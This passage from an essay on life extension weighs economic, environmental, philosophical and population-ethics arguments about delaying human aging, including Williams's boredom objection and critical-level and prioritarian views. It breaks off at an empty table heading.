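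Kuruc and Manley cite two estimates of how large the effect is. After the Second World War, the Allies distributed German refugees from neighboring countries among places almost at random. Michael Peters found that income per head in a place was later 0.5 to 0.7 percent higher for each 1 percent the refugees added to its population. Maya Eden and Kuruc calculated 0.3 to 0.5 percent from research on how inventions come about. Kuruc and Manley use 0.5 and multiply it by the 50 percent rise in the number of workers, which gives a 25 percent rise in income per head.

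That figure is at the high end of what the evidence supports. It is based on 50 percent growth in the number of workers, which is reasonable if workers produce most of the ideas. But both estimates are for growth in population, which delayed aging raises by 25 percent. Multiplying 25 percent by 0.5 gives a gain of 12.5 percent, and the lower value of 0.3 gives 7.5 percent. Combined with the 20 percent gain from having more workers per head, income would then rise by about 30 to 35 percent rather than 50. Peters's evidence also comes from places within one country, and a town that receives refugees can attract businesses from elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

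Kuruc and Manley add a historical argument from the economist Michael Kremer. Income grew slowly for thousands of years while the population was small, and faster as the population grew. Kremer also found that among regions long cut off from one another, those that started with larger populations were richer when Europeans reached them. Kuruc and Manley acknowledge that the worldwide pattern could have other explanations, such as rising income causing population growth. The comparison between isolated regions is better evidence, but there were only a few such regions.

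### The environmental cost

More people also use more land, energy and materials. *Will Plant Genome Editing Play a Decisive Role in “Quantum-Leap” Improvements*, a review of crop research, says that no country currently meets its people's basic needs while staying within the planet's environmental limits, and that population and consumption cannot both grow forever. UN officials are hopeful that the lower expected population peak could mean less pressure on the environment, according to EcoWatch.

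Kuruc and Manley reply that earlier warnings of this kind proved wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was lost, but hunger and extreme poverty became less common as the population grew. They also argue that if natural resources seriously limited people's income, resource owners could charge much more. This is a good argument about farmland and copper but a poor one about the climate or wild species, because nobody owns them and a shortage does not show up in a price.

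Kuruc and Manley also argue that the timing would limit the effect on the climate. If people began taking the treatment in 2050, the population would not be much larger until 2070 or 2080. They expect the world to be close to carbon neutral by then, so the extra people would add little to warming and could help to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The argument fails if countries miss their targets by several decades, because the extra people would then add to emissions. Carbon neutrality also would not reduce the amount of land and water that people need.

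However, reducing the population for environmental reasons doesn't require short lives. Basten and colleagues observe that ecologists have long wanted fewer people and assumed that disasters would reduce the population. In their projections with 1.5 children per woman, world population falls below 3 billion by 2200 even though people everywhere live to 100 on average.

If aging ended completely and fertility stopped falling, the population could keep growing for a very long time. For that case, Kuruc and Manley suggest requiring people who choose not to age to make up for the harm they cause others. Unlike Davis's limit on children, this would let someone who could afford it have both a long life and a large family. But a 300-year-old who lives modestly might do less damage in a year than a wealthy 30-year-old, so taxing everyone's emissions and land use would address the harm more directly.

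## Whether the extra years would be good to live

Economists who put a money value on longer lives assume that a healthy year is worth having. Some philosophers doubt that this would stay true in a very long life, and others think extra years add nothing to a life that is already full. Both doubts concern people who stay healthy, so better medicine would not settle them.

### The Makropulos case

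The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in a 1973 essay about a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a court physician who tried out an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. At 342 she still has the body of a woman in her prime, but she is bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

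Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that you will be alive anyway. People want their toothaches treated, but nobody stays alive in order to visit the dentist. A categorical desire, such as the wish to bring up a child or finish a book, gives you a reason to go on living. Drawing on the accounts by Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, and Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, we can set out the argument like this:

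1. People have reason to go on living only while they have categorical desires.
2. A person's character limits what they can care about, so someone whose character stays the same has a finite stock of these desires.
3. In a long enough life they will satisfy or lose all of them, and become bored and indifferent.
4. If their character changes enough to supply new desires, the person who has those desires is someone else, or has aims too remote from theirs to give them a reason to want that future now.
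5. So nobody has good reason to want to live forever.

Greene notes that the argument applies to any life long enough to use up the stock, even one that eventually ends. With delayed aging, nobody would come close to age 342. If people didn't age at all, about 71 percent would reach it, so if Makropulos is typical, most people would eventually share her problem.

A character in a play cannot show how most people would respond to such a life, and philosophers who try to imagine it disagree. Thomas Nagel could not imagine ever tiring of life, and wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored.

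### Pleasures that don't wear out

The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 that a stable character need not run out of reasons to live. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarizes his distinction between self-exhausting pleasures and repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again, but good food, music and sex keep giving pleasure as long as people space them out.

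Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. This shows that repetition needn't be boring, but it doesn't refute Williams, because thirst is a clear case of a conditional desire, one that people have because they are alive and that gives them no reason to stay alive. Fischer's better example is a comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, but without love or achievement. Such a life lacks much of what people care about most, but it's hard to believe that someone living it would have no reason to prefer it to death.

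The stronger reply concerns desires that aren't about one's own experiences. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think pessimists picture the world's projects as books in a large but finite library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. But people keep writing novels, new diseases appear, and each friendship is with a different person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has seen billions of artworks and got everything there is to get from them. That might happen if art only supplied information, but people who reread a novel at 60 get something different from it than they did at 20. The library comparison fits the fundamental laws of physics better, since there may be only so many to discover, though people would still have to apply them.

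Williams's claim about becoming someone else is also doubtful, because people already change that much in an ordinary lifetime. A woman of 60 has forgotten most of what happened when she was eight and shares few of the aims she had then. Few people would conclude that the eight-year-old had no reason to want to reach 60. She changed gradually, and at each stage she cared about how her life would go in the next one.

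Greene thinks forgetting would even help. A meal at a favorite restaurant seems stale only if you remember the earlier ones, so a person whose memories faded over the centuries could repeat almost anything and find it fresh. They could remain the same person through overlapping memories, recalling a time when they still recalled an earlier one. But they would also forget the people they once loved. Someone who wants to live on for the sake of a particular husband or daughter may not care much about a future in which they can't remember them. So a 30-year-old today might have less reason to want the years after age 500 than the next 50 years, even if those later years were excellent.

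Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, defends Williams with a more modest premise. People might run out of things to live for, even if this is not inevitable, and anyone who did would have died too late. According to Burley (2009), Fischer answered a similar point by observing that we don't require boredom to be unthinkable in an ordinary life. The danger also has to be weighed against the years that come before it. If someone lost interest in life at 340 and died at 350, dying at 80 would have spared them ten bad years but taken away 260 good ones.

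Those ten years might be avoidable, too. Greene points out that doctors already treat depression, which often involves the same loss of desire, and nobody thinks a patient who recovers has become a different person. People who were sure they had lived long enough could also let aging resume if the treatment needed renewing, as the elixir did.

### Deadlines and seriousness

The physician and bioethicist Leon Kass worries instead that people with more time would do less with it. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay based on a 2000 lecture in Jerusalem, Kass argues that mortality makes people engage with life, take it seriously, love what is beautiful because it will not last, and act nobly by risking or spending their lives for others. Most critics of immortality don't object to modest extensions, but Kass applies the point about engagement to an extra 20 years. He asks whether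 professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 percent more tennis, and what someone would do for 15 years after running Microsoft or Harvard for 25.

Asking whether the extra years would bring 25 percent more pleasure sets the standard too high, because they could be worth having even if they brought less. People could also use the time to take up something new. A former president of Harvard, for example, could learn the cello.

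Kass's claim about seriousness is harder to dismiss. Many people work best with a deadline, and Kass thinks that knowing we will die supplies one for life. But a lifespan of 100 years would hardly weaken that deadline. A 40-year-old would have 60 years left, the same as a 20-year-old in the baseline, and 20-year-olds already make serious commitments such as falling in love, training for careers and joining armies. With a lifespan of 150 years, a 90-year-old would have 60 years left.

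Life expectancy in the richest countries was about 47 in 1900, and Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin observe that living much longer than our ancestors has not made us listless. But much of the rise came from fewer children dying, so adults' remaining life expectancy grew by much less, which weakens the comparison. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, doubted from experience that approaching death makes people think more seriously about life: "I'm 75 now, and that certainly hasn't been my experience."

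Kass concedes that the desire to understand and the best friendships may not need a deadline. These exceptions matter because learning and friendship are a large part of many good lives.

Kass also says that people become jaded simply by living. After enough disappointments, little surprises them and their ambitions shrink. Nobody can test this properly yet, because everyone with 80 years of experience also has an 80-year-old brain. If Kass is right, a treatment that kept people's bodies young would still leave some of them tired of the world. Kass's remedy is renewal through children, who see everything afresh, and Kass regards the wish never to age as hostile to them. There would still be plenty of children if aging were only delayed, but if it ended and the population stayed the same size, children would be so rare that many people could go weeks without meeting one.

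Two of Kass's other warnings apply mainly to a world without aging. One is that death would always come as a shock, because no decline would prepare people for it. The other is about parents outliving their children. In the no-aging case, a parent and a newborn child have the same risk of dying each year, so each is equally likely to die first. A parent of two would have about a two in three chance of outliving at least one of them, though usually after more than a century together.

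The other is about courage. Kass writes that immortals cannot be noble because they have nothing to lose, but people who didn't age could still be killed, and they would have *more* to lose. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death takes an average of about a day and a half of life from someone with 40 years left, and more than five weeks from someone with 1,000 years left. Running into a burning building would therefore take more courage than it does now, and fewer people might be willing to be firefighters.

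### Lives that can end and lives that can't

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that people who wish to live forever are confused. In *death afterlife justice and value*, an interview with Marshall, he says that they usually want their present lives to continue, but that limited time shapes those lives throughout. In his view, people form values largely because they have to choose what to do with that time, and we have little idea what would matter to an immortal being, if anything did.

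Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife* argues that we need death in order to value our lives. It gives three reasons, which the philosopher John Danaher sets out in an essay published by IEET. First, we judge success by stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for most adults. Second, ideas such as danger, illness and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. Third, choices matter because choosing one thing means giving up another, which would no longer be true if there were always time for both.

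Danaher points out that Scheffler argues against a life that *cannot* end. Most supporters of life extension want a life that could still end through an accident, or at least by choice. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin likewise distinguish true immortality, in which nothing can kill you, from medical immortality, which only protects you from disease and aging. Outside religion, only medical immortality is a realistic hope.

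The distinction removes much of the objection. If people lived to 100 or 150, time would still be scarce, and none of Scheffler's three reasons suggests that their values would largely change. Even in a life of 1,000 years, danger and loss would mean what they do now. The stages of life would change more. Childhood would remain, but people would no longer have to plan marriage, children and retirement around aging. Danaher doubts that this matters much, because people could divide a long life in other ways. Greene imagines a philosophy professor with 50 years left on a contract who expects to do something else afterward.

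Longer lives would also change people's choices. Todd May, quoted by Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, wanted to be a novelist but became a philosopher. Someone who lived 1,000 years would probably have time for both, and May thinks this would remove one of life's great sadnesses but also make choices and relationships less serious. Without aging, a person's remaining life expectancy would never shrink, so they would have as good a reason to put off writing a novel at 150 or 550 as at 50.

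But other things besides death make time scarce. A publisher wants the manuscript by spring, and a daughter is six for only one year. Most people are also impatient. If someone values a pleasure 3 percent less for each year they have to wait, a pleasure 100 years away counts for about 5 percent of its full value. Such a person would plan in much the same way whether they expected to live 200 years or 1,000. Greene also quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who observes that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they hardly understand that they will die.

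According to the abstract of Scheffler's paper *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, it is reasonable to fear dying, and our confidence in what we value depends far more on other people surviving us than on our own survival. The second claim gives a reason to worry about human extinction, or a world where nobody is born any more, but not about people living to 100.

### Whether a full life can get better

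MacLean's *Longevity* (Journal of Practical Ethics, 2024), mostly written in 2005, rejects Williams's claim about boredom. MacLean sees no reason why people should ever tire of rereading *Pride and Prejudice* if they leave long enough gaps. But he denies that the extra years would make their lives better.

MacLean's argument depends on separating a person's interests from the value of their life. You have an interest in eating an ice cream on a hot day, but if the shop is closed, your life as a whole is no worse. People looking back on a dead friend's life don't count a toothache from 20 years earlier against it. If Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both had full and happy lives, hers was no better for lasting six years longer. So MacLean rejects the philosopher John Broome's view that a life is worth as much as the good things in it.

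MacLean thinks that achievements don't simply add up either. Another self-portrait by Rembrandt would not make him a greater painter, since nearly a hundred are already known. Manet's last paintings, of flowers in glass vases, do add to the value of his life, because he had done nothing quite like them before. Most people achieve nothing of that kind in their last ten years. MacLean concludes that more years usually add nothing to the value of a life that is already full, and that rich countries should not spend money on extending the normal lifespan.

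MacLean is right that we don't judge a life by adding up its pleasant moments, but his conclusion is too strong. He says that teaching for 40 years rather than five makes a gifted teacher's life better, while a few years more or less make no difference to it "in the slightest degree". These claims can't both be true. If taking two years off a career never made any difference, we could go from 40 years to 38, then to 36, and eventually to four without making the teacher's life any worse. Some of those steps must matter, and probably they all matter a little.

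Another problem with the practical conclusion is that, by the same reasoning, toothaches don't affect the value of a life, yet no one thinks this is a reason to stop paying for dentists. People want to be free of pain because of how it feels, however others later judge their lives. MacLean accepts that healthy old people have a reasonable interest in living longer, but replies that some public decisions, such as those about justice, shouldn't be based on adding up people's interests. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the interest in living longer should count for so little.

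MacLean is also thinking of years added after a full life, when most people have stopped working. But delayed aging would give people 20 more years of full ability, nearly half the length of a baseline career, to do something new. MacLean admits that people's idea of a full life depends on how long they expect to live, so if people normally lived to 100, dying at 80 might seem too soon. He replies that 80 years are enough by our present standards and that we have no reason to change them.

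### The reversal test

Kuruc and Manley ask us to imagine that people had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer than they do. Nobody would then propose bringing aging forward by 20 years to make life more meaningful, and if a virus had that effect, people would work extremely hard to find a cure. This kind of argument is called a reversal test. If a longer life would be worse than the present one, a shorter life might be better, and anyone who thinks that both would be worse has to explain why the present length is about right. Kuruc and Manley know of no reason to think it is, since the human lifespan did not evolve to make life meaningful.

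Most of us would refuse to impose earlier aging even on people who have not been born yet, who would never expect to live to 100. So our resistance doesn't seem to depend only on the plans that an earlier death would ruin. If it did, it would not show that longer lives are better.

The test is strong evidence that 20 more years would not rob life of its meaning. It is weaker evidence about a life of 1,000 years, because there could be a best length somewhere above 100. Kass does not claim to know where the limit should be. He asks whether ten more years would be reasonable, then fifteen or twenty, and finds no principle for stopping. He concludes that people who ask for a few more years really want never to die. But the lack of a stopping point could equally mean that 80 is not a special number.

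Kuruc and Manley add that psychological research doesn't support the saying that death gives life meaning. Reminders of death seem to threaten people's sense of meaning, and some people respond by clinging more tightly to an ideology. This evidence is limited because a brief reminder in an experiment differs from a lifetime of knowing one will die.

### Do later years add less?

If people do the most worthwhile things first, each later stretch of life would be worth somewhat less than the one before. But skills, knowledge and long friendships build up, which could make later years better. The table uses invented percentages to show how much this matters if the value of each 20-year period changes at a steady rate.

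| Each 20 years compared with the last 20 | Gain from living to 100 instead of 80 | Value of 1,000 years compared with 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10% less | 19% | 2.9 times |
| Worth the same | 25% | 12.5 times |
| Worth 10% more | 32% | 251 times |

For delayed aging, the gain is large in every row, and the direction makes a modest difference. For a life of 1,000 years, the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the direction. The last row is not believable for a life that long, because nobody's friendships or skills could keep improving at the same rate for 50 consecutive periods.

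Some philosophers expect a steeper fall. Greene discusses Ben Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes, and David Blumenfeld's view that only real novelty matters much in the end. On either view, extra years could eventually be worth nothing, but they still wouldn't make the longer life worse. Greene imagines someone who lives an ordinary life and then, instead of dying, enters a machine that provides endless pleasure. Even if that time is worthless, it's hard to see how it could spoil the good years before it.

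However, MacLean cites research by Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman suggesting that people will remember a three-week trip to Spain as less enjoyable than a shorter one if the third week is pleasant but less so than the first two. Whether the longer trip is worse depends on whether memories matter more than the days themselves.

To do the best things first, people would also have to know at 20 what they will find most worthwhile, and many don't. They choose a career or a partner before they know much about either, and a second attempt at 70 could go better. For the first few decades beyond 80, gains from experience could plausibly offset much of the loss from having already done the best things, though some decline seems likely over many centuries.

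### What people say they want

Surveys seem to show little demand for much longer lives. In 2013, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reported that 56 percent of Americans would refuse treatments to slow aging and live to at least 120, although 68 percent thought most other people would accept them. HuffPost's *Radical Life Extension, Anti-Aging Prospects Draw Wary Response* gave the median ideal lifespan as 90 years. *To Live or Die* found that among 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, only about a quarter wanted to reach 100, and a fifth wanted to die before 80. In a 2018 Japanese internet survey discussed in *How Long Would You Like to Live*, people wanted to live 77.1 years on average, less than the life expectancy of either sex.

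Many of these people may be picturing extra years of frailty. In the Japanese survey, those who wanted shorter lives were more often worried about illness, poverty and isolation in old age. The commentary *Should we treat aging as a disease* mentions the same explanation for the Pew results, that people assumed they would be as ill during the added years as old people are today.

Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, found that promising good health in a survey raised interest in much longer lives about tenfold. The review *Bridging expectations and science* reports that when the survey made no promise about health, 65.3 percent of people wanted to live no longer than 85 years. With physical and mental health assured, 79.7 percent wanted to live more than 120 years, and 53.1 percent wanted to live indefinitely.

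The wording also matters for public policy. Kuruc and Manley report that 41 percent of Americans in the Pew survey thought treatments that let the average person reach 120 would be good for society, and 51 percent disagreed. In 2022, Public Policy Polling asked instead about research that would treat cellular aging to prevent or delay cancer, dementia and heart disease all at once. 69 percent were in favor and 8 percent against, though only half wanted the government to make more funding a priority.

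People may lose interest in extra years beyond a certain lifespan. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey of 198 British people, who strongly preferred future populations with fewer people and longer lives. Their preference began to reverse once lives reached 150 years. But they were also choosing how many people should exist, so their answers don't show how much a year beyond 150 would be worth to the person living it.

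Surveys can't measure how people would feel at 150. Someone who says at 40 that 90 years would be enough may well want another year at 89 if they are still healthy. MacLean observes that the desire to live is one of the few desires that don't shrink as we satisfy them. At 85, his mother had Alzheimer's disease and little interest in anything more than six months ahead, but she still exercised, ate carefully and took her medicine every day.

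## Longer lives or more lives

An extra year of life can be good for the person who lives it but do more good as part of someone else's life. To isolate the question of whether longer lives are better than more lives, *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) compares two histories. In the first, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion replace them and live for 100 years. In the second, the original five billion live for 200 years and nobody replaces them. Every year is equally good for everyone, so each history contains a trillion good years.

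Many people think extension is better than replacement here, and some think so even if it produces slightly less total well-being. It is surprisingly hard to find a moral theory that explains why without having terrible implications in other cases.

### Totals and averages

On the total view, extension and replacement are equally good. Arrhenius shows that the same verdict follows from a weaker principle called Neutrality. Under this principle, if two outcomes have the same total well-being, and everyone within each outcome is equally well off, then neither is better, other things being equal. Many theories that also give weight to equality or rights satisfy Neutrality. Anyone who accepts it has to choose between longer lives and more lives based on practical effects, such as whether a long-lived society would be richer or happier.

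One way to reject Neutrality is to say that people who already exist have a right to go on living. The life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey thinks no human right is more basic, and that failing to extend someone's life is morally the same as shortening it. Arrhenius finds merely postulating such a right unsatisfactory. The argument also requires us to deny that killing people is morally different from letting them die, and most people believe it is different.

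The average view favors extension if we average over lives, because the average life contains 200 good years instead of 100. If we instead average over the people alive at each moment, extension and replacement are equally good, because everyone alive at any moment is equally well off in both. A well-known defect of the average view is that it implies that if everyone alive is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder makes the world better, because it raises the average.

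### A minimum standard for new lives

The philosopher John Broome defends a version of the critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if its lifetime well-being exceeds some positive level k. Each life counts for its well-being minus k. Let n be five billion and w the well-being of a 100-year life. Replacement is then worth 2n(w − k) and extension n(2w − k), so the difference is

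2n(w − k) − n(2w − k) = −nk

Replacement is worse by nk because the critical level, k, is subtracted once for each person, and replacement involves twice as many people. If k equals the value of 40 good years, replacement is worse by the equivalent of 200 billion good years.

Broome supports the view with the example of a couple who can either extend their child's life or have another baby. Most people would extend the child's life. Arrhenius suspects that the critical-level view gives the right answer here for the wrong reason, and changes the example to test this. Suppose the couple will have a second child in any case. They can extend the first child's life and have a second child with a short life, or leave the first child's life short and have a different second child with a long one. Both options contain one long life and one short one, so the critical-level view is indifferent. Most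 people would still help the first child, because then nobody ends up worse off than they could have been. (The philosopher Krister Bykvist adds that the example may also draw on our beliefs about what parents owe their children, which tell us little about which outcomes are better.)

The formula favors putting a given amount of well-being into as few people as possible, however long they live, so it would equally favor five billion people who lived for 100 years and were twice as happy. It also favors 1,000-year lives over twice as many 500-year lives, with no upper limit. Broome himself was unsure that giving a 100-year-old another century would be better than having a new person live for 100 years. Even if every year is full of pain, the critical-level view ranks five billion people suffering for 200 years as better than ten billion suffering for 100.

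The most serious problem is how high the level has to be. Suppose the level, k, is the value of 40 very good years, and the couple's existing child will live 80 such years if they have no more children. If they have another baby, the baby will live 80 such years but the first child will live only 41. The outcome is worth 80 − 40 = 40 with one child and (80 − 40) + (41 − 40) = 41 with two. So on this view the couple should have the baby, even though their first child loses 39 years of life. To avoid this conclusion, the level has to be higher still.

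But a high level makes good lives count as bad for the world. If k is 40, adding a hundred people who each enjoy 39 very good years lowers the value of the world by 100. Adding one person whose life is so painful that its well-being is −50 lowers it by only 90. It would therefore be better to add the one tormented life than the hundred good ones, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. The view also implies that, for any number of people in torment, however severe, adding some larger number of people with good lives would be worse.

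A defender could choose a low level instead, since extension is better in the original comparison whenever k is above zero. But a low level makes a difference only when the two options contain nearly equal total well-being. If k is worth five good years, extension is better only if each 200-year life contains more than 195 years' worth of well-being. If k is worth 40, each life needs only more than 160. So the critical-level view can strongly support longer lives only at levels where the Sadistic Conclusion is hardest to accept.

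### Being worse off than you could have been

The changed example of the couple suggests a different theory, which Arrhenius calls comparativism. It holds that an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. This loss counts against the outcome in addition to its effect on total well-being, and only people who would exist in both outcomes can suffer it. Julian Savulescu, Nick Bostrom and others suggested the theory to Arrhenius as a defense of life extension.

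In the original comparison, replacement leaves five billion people with 100 years fewer than they could have had. Extension leaves nobody worse off, because the second five billion never exist and so can't lose anything. Since the totals are equal, comparativism favors extension. The theory can also protect people who don't exist yet. Suppose a woman can have two embryos implanted and each child will live to 100, or she can have only one implanted and that child will live to 200, thanks to a therapy that is unsafe for twins. One of the children exists either way, and comparativism favors the longer life for that child.

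In its simple form, though, the theory contradicts itself. Suppose that Anna has 10 units of well-being and Ben 5 in one outcome, Ben has 10 and Carla 5 in a second, and Carla has 10 and Anna 5 in a third. The theory ranks the second outcome above the first because Ben is better off in it, the third above the second because Carla is, and the first above the third because Anna is. Together, these rankings imply that each outcome is better than itself, which is impossible. Arrhenius repairs this by comparing each person's well-being with the most they could have had in any available outcome. Each outcome then has a total of 15 and a loss of 5, so all three are equally good, and extending lives still ranks above replacing people.

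The repaired theory has trouble with cases in which one generation gains at the expense of the next. Arrhenius imagines an energy policy that lets people alive today live longer but produces waste that shortens the lives of people in the future. Without the policy, different people would be born later, and they would live as long as the present generation. Suppose that with the policy the present generation lives to 100 and the next to 60, and that without it everyone lives to 80. The total years lived are the same, and most people would prefer that everyone live to 80. But comparativism favors the policy, because without it the present generation loses 20 years it could have had, while with it nobody loses anything, since the people who die at 60 would otherwise never have been born. If a lost year counts as much as a lived one, comparativism favors the policy even if the next generation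 lives only to 50, although there is then less life overall and it is very unequally shared.

Comparativism can also favor shorter lives. Suppose ten people could each have a long life worth 10 units, for a total of 100. Alternatively, they could each have a short life worth 1, alongside 200 new people with equally short lives. The ten would lose 90 units in total, so the second outcome is worth 210 − 90 = 120, which is more than 100. If losses carry a heavier penalty, more new people are needed to outweigh them. If the penalty is so heavy that no number of new people could outweigh it, even a pinprick to one existing person matters more than whether vast numbers of future people have wonderful lives or barely tolerable ones.

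Arrhenius concludes that comparativism supports life extension either very weakly or only with unacceptable implications. "Very weakly" seems to understate how much it protects existing people. In the example with ten people, new lives justify shortening anyone's life only if they raise total well-being above 190, nearly double the original 100. The energy policy example is more damaging to comparativism, because a generation that extended its own life and left a poorer world behind would be doing something similar.

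Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, adds an objection that is harder to avoid. Suppose we can either leave Adam alone in the world with a life worth 10, or raise him to 11 and create three more people, one with a life worth 10 and two with lives worth 1. If there is only one way to create them, doing so is much better. It scores 23, while leaving Adam alone scores 10 − 1 = 9, because he could have had 11. But suppose there are three ways, which differ only in which new person gets the best life. In each, two people are 9 units worse off than they could have been, so its value drops to 23 − 18 = 5. Leaving Adam alone becomes the best choice, even though every alternative is better for him and adds only good lives.

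We could try to fix this by comparing people with the average of what they could have had, not the best, but Lewis finds that this leads to other strange results. Given a suitable set of options, it ranks a world of 100 people, with one life worth 10 and the rest worth 1, above a different world of 99 people, with one life worth 100 and the rest worth 1. One extra life worth 1 then outweighs 90 units of well-being for the best-off person. These sets of options are contrived, but real choices about the future have far more than four possible outcomes, and most of them change who is born.

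### Counting only people who exist either way

Comparativism is one of several person-affecting views, which give more weight to the well-being of people who will exist whatever we choose than to that of people our choice would create. The strictest of these views gives the second group no weight. It provides the simplest case for life extension, because the extra years benefit people who are already alive and fewer births don't count as a loss.

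But strict views also rank outcomes in cycles, and Lewis shows that a series of steps, each ranked as an improvement, can end in an outcome worse than the first. In the table, each outcome is better than the one before it for the only person who exists in both.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 10 | 5 | never exists |
| Outcome 2 | never exists | 6 | 1 |
| Outcome 3 | 1 | never exists | 2 |
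| Outcome 4 | 2 | 1 | never exists |

Moving from outcome 1 to 2 helps Ben, moving to 3 helps Carla, and moving to 4 helps Anna. Under the strict view, each step is an improvement. But outcome 4 contains the same two people as outcome 1, and both are much worse off.

More moderate versions have the same problem. Suppose that new people count fully and people who exist either way count only 10 percent extra. Lewis constructs a series in which Anna and Ben start with 100 and 50 units and end with 99 and 48. Each step lowers the total by one unit, but the one person who exists both before and after it gains at least 20. The 10 percent bonus on that gain adds at least 2 units, which makes each step look worthwhile.

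No real society could follow this spiral, because once Anna exists we can't move to an outcome in which she never did. A planner who chose before any of them existed could also consider all four outcomes together, but would need some way to rank them, and comparing people with their best available alternative leads back to the problem with Adam. Lewis takes the circles as a reason to give up person-affecting views. They might equally be a reason to keep looking for a better version, since the total view also has unwelcome implications. For example, it implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes.

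### Giving years to people who have none

Lewis argues against person-affecting views, then uses the prioritarian view to argue that life extension is wrong. On the prioritarian view, a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. The universe can support only a finite amount of life, because energy and matter will eventually run out. Someone who has already had 80 good years is well off compared with someone who has had none, so another 80 years of life would do more good if they went to a new person than if they extended the old person's life.

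We can put this into numbers by taking the square root of each person's lifetime well-being before adding the lives together, which makes later gains count for less. Two lives worth 100 each score 10 + 10 = 20, while one life worth 200 scores only 14.1. The long life would have to be worth 400 to match the two shorter ones, so each of its 200 years would have to be twice as good.

Lewis thinks we already reason like this about age. If a frail 20-year-old and a healthy 80-year-old are trapped in a burning house, and either would live ten more years if rescued, most of us would save the 20-year-old because the 80-year-old has already had more life. Lewis extends this reasoning to people who might never exist. In Lewis's example, ten people don't yet know which of them will be born. They can agree either that one of them will live for 700 years and the others will never exist, or that all ten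 will live for 70 years, one after another. Lewis expects them to choose a certain 70 years over a one-in-ten chance of 700.

The lottery's result depends on who takes part. If only people who will actually be born took part, they would all vote for 700 years, because they would be sure of getting them. By including people who may never exist, Lewis treats never existing as a loss. Many philosophers deny that it can be one, because there would be nobody to suffer it. Lewis replies that a guardian angel who cared about a possible person would want that person to have a good life rather than none. That may be so, but if the person never exists, the angel has nobody to care about. The square-root argument is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to be harmed by not being born.

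Both versions seem to prove too much, because they imply that we should fill the world with people who die as soon as possible. If two lives of 100 years are better than one of 200, then four lives of 50 years are better still, at 28.3, and 200 lives of one year score 200. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint", after *Logan's Run*, a story in which society kills everyone at a fixed young age. He replies that children's lives are partly an investment in adulthood. Adults can fall in love, raise families and appreciate art in ways that small children can't, so a society of short lives would keep raising children who die before they can do these things.

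The reply works only if the early years are worth very little. Suppose that the first 20 years have no value except as preparation, and that every later year is equally good. Suppose also that we raise each person's lifetime well-being to some power a between 0 and 1, where a = ½ is the square root. A fixed stock of life-years then does the most good when each life lasts

L = 20/(1 − a)

With the square root, the best length is only 40 years, far short of what most people would call a full life. A power of 0.75 makes it 80 years, 0.8 makes it 100, and 0.9 makes it 200. A lower power gives more priority to the worse off. Doubling someone's lifetime well-being makes their life count for 41 percent more with the square root, 68 percent more with a power of 0.75, and 87 percent more with 0.9. So prioritarians need not oppose longer lives, even when the stock of years is fixed. Those who give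 only mild priority to the worse off should welcome lives of 100 or even 200 years.

Lewis also expects later years to be worth less than earlier ones, which would make the best lifespan shorter. He would rather have a certain 60 years than a three in four chance of 80, and suggests that lives of 50 to 60 years, with a third more people to live them, would improve on the present. He concludes that medicine should aim to relieve suffering and treat longer life as an unwanted side effect, and that governments might even pay people to enjoy themselves in ways that shorten their lives, such as smoking and drinking. Most people would sooner give up one of his premises than accept these conclusions. His preference for a certain 60 years is also hard to separate from an ordinary dislike of risk, which may have nothing to do with how we should divide years between people.

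Lewis has since changed his mind and tentatively favors life extension. He still thinks that concern for the worse off counts against it, but he expects people who stay young for longer to build greater skills and make less short-sighted decisions. He also has some sympathy for the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that being the same person over time is a less deep fact than it seems. If Parfit is right, it matters less whether 160 years belong to one person or two, which weakens the case against long lives and part of the case for them.

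### What each side holds fixed

Kuruc and Manley claim that the value of delaying aging is robust across ethical theories. This seems to contradict Lewis, but much of the conflict arises because they compare different things. Kuruc and Manley hold the number of people fixed, so longer lives increase the total amount of life, whereas Arrhenius and Lewis hold that total fixed, so longer lives mean fewer people.

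MacLean compares a world in which everyone lives to 80 with one in which everyone lives to 100, keeping the number of people alive at any one time the same. (Peter Singer's argument against a life-extending drug has a similar structure.) The total years of life are then the same too. If 80 million people are always alive, 500 million are born over 500 years in the first world and 400 million in the second, and both worlds contain 40 billion years of life. MacLean prefers the world with more people because he thinks newcomers and young people would bring more to a culture than additional old people would, not because of any theory about how to divide up well-being.

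The table applies the theories to delayed aging. It starts with 100 people who each live 80 equally good years. In the second column, the same 100 people live to 100. In the third, the total stays at 8,000 years, so there are only 80 people, each living to 100. The last column gives the share of births that delayed aging could prevent before it stopped being an improvement.

| View | Same number of people | Same total years | Births that could be lost |
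|---|---|---|---|
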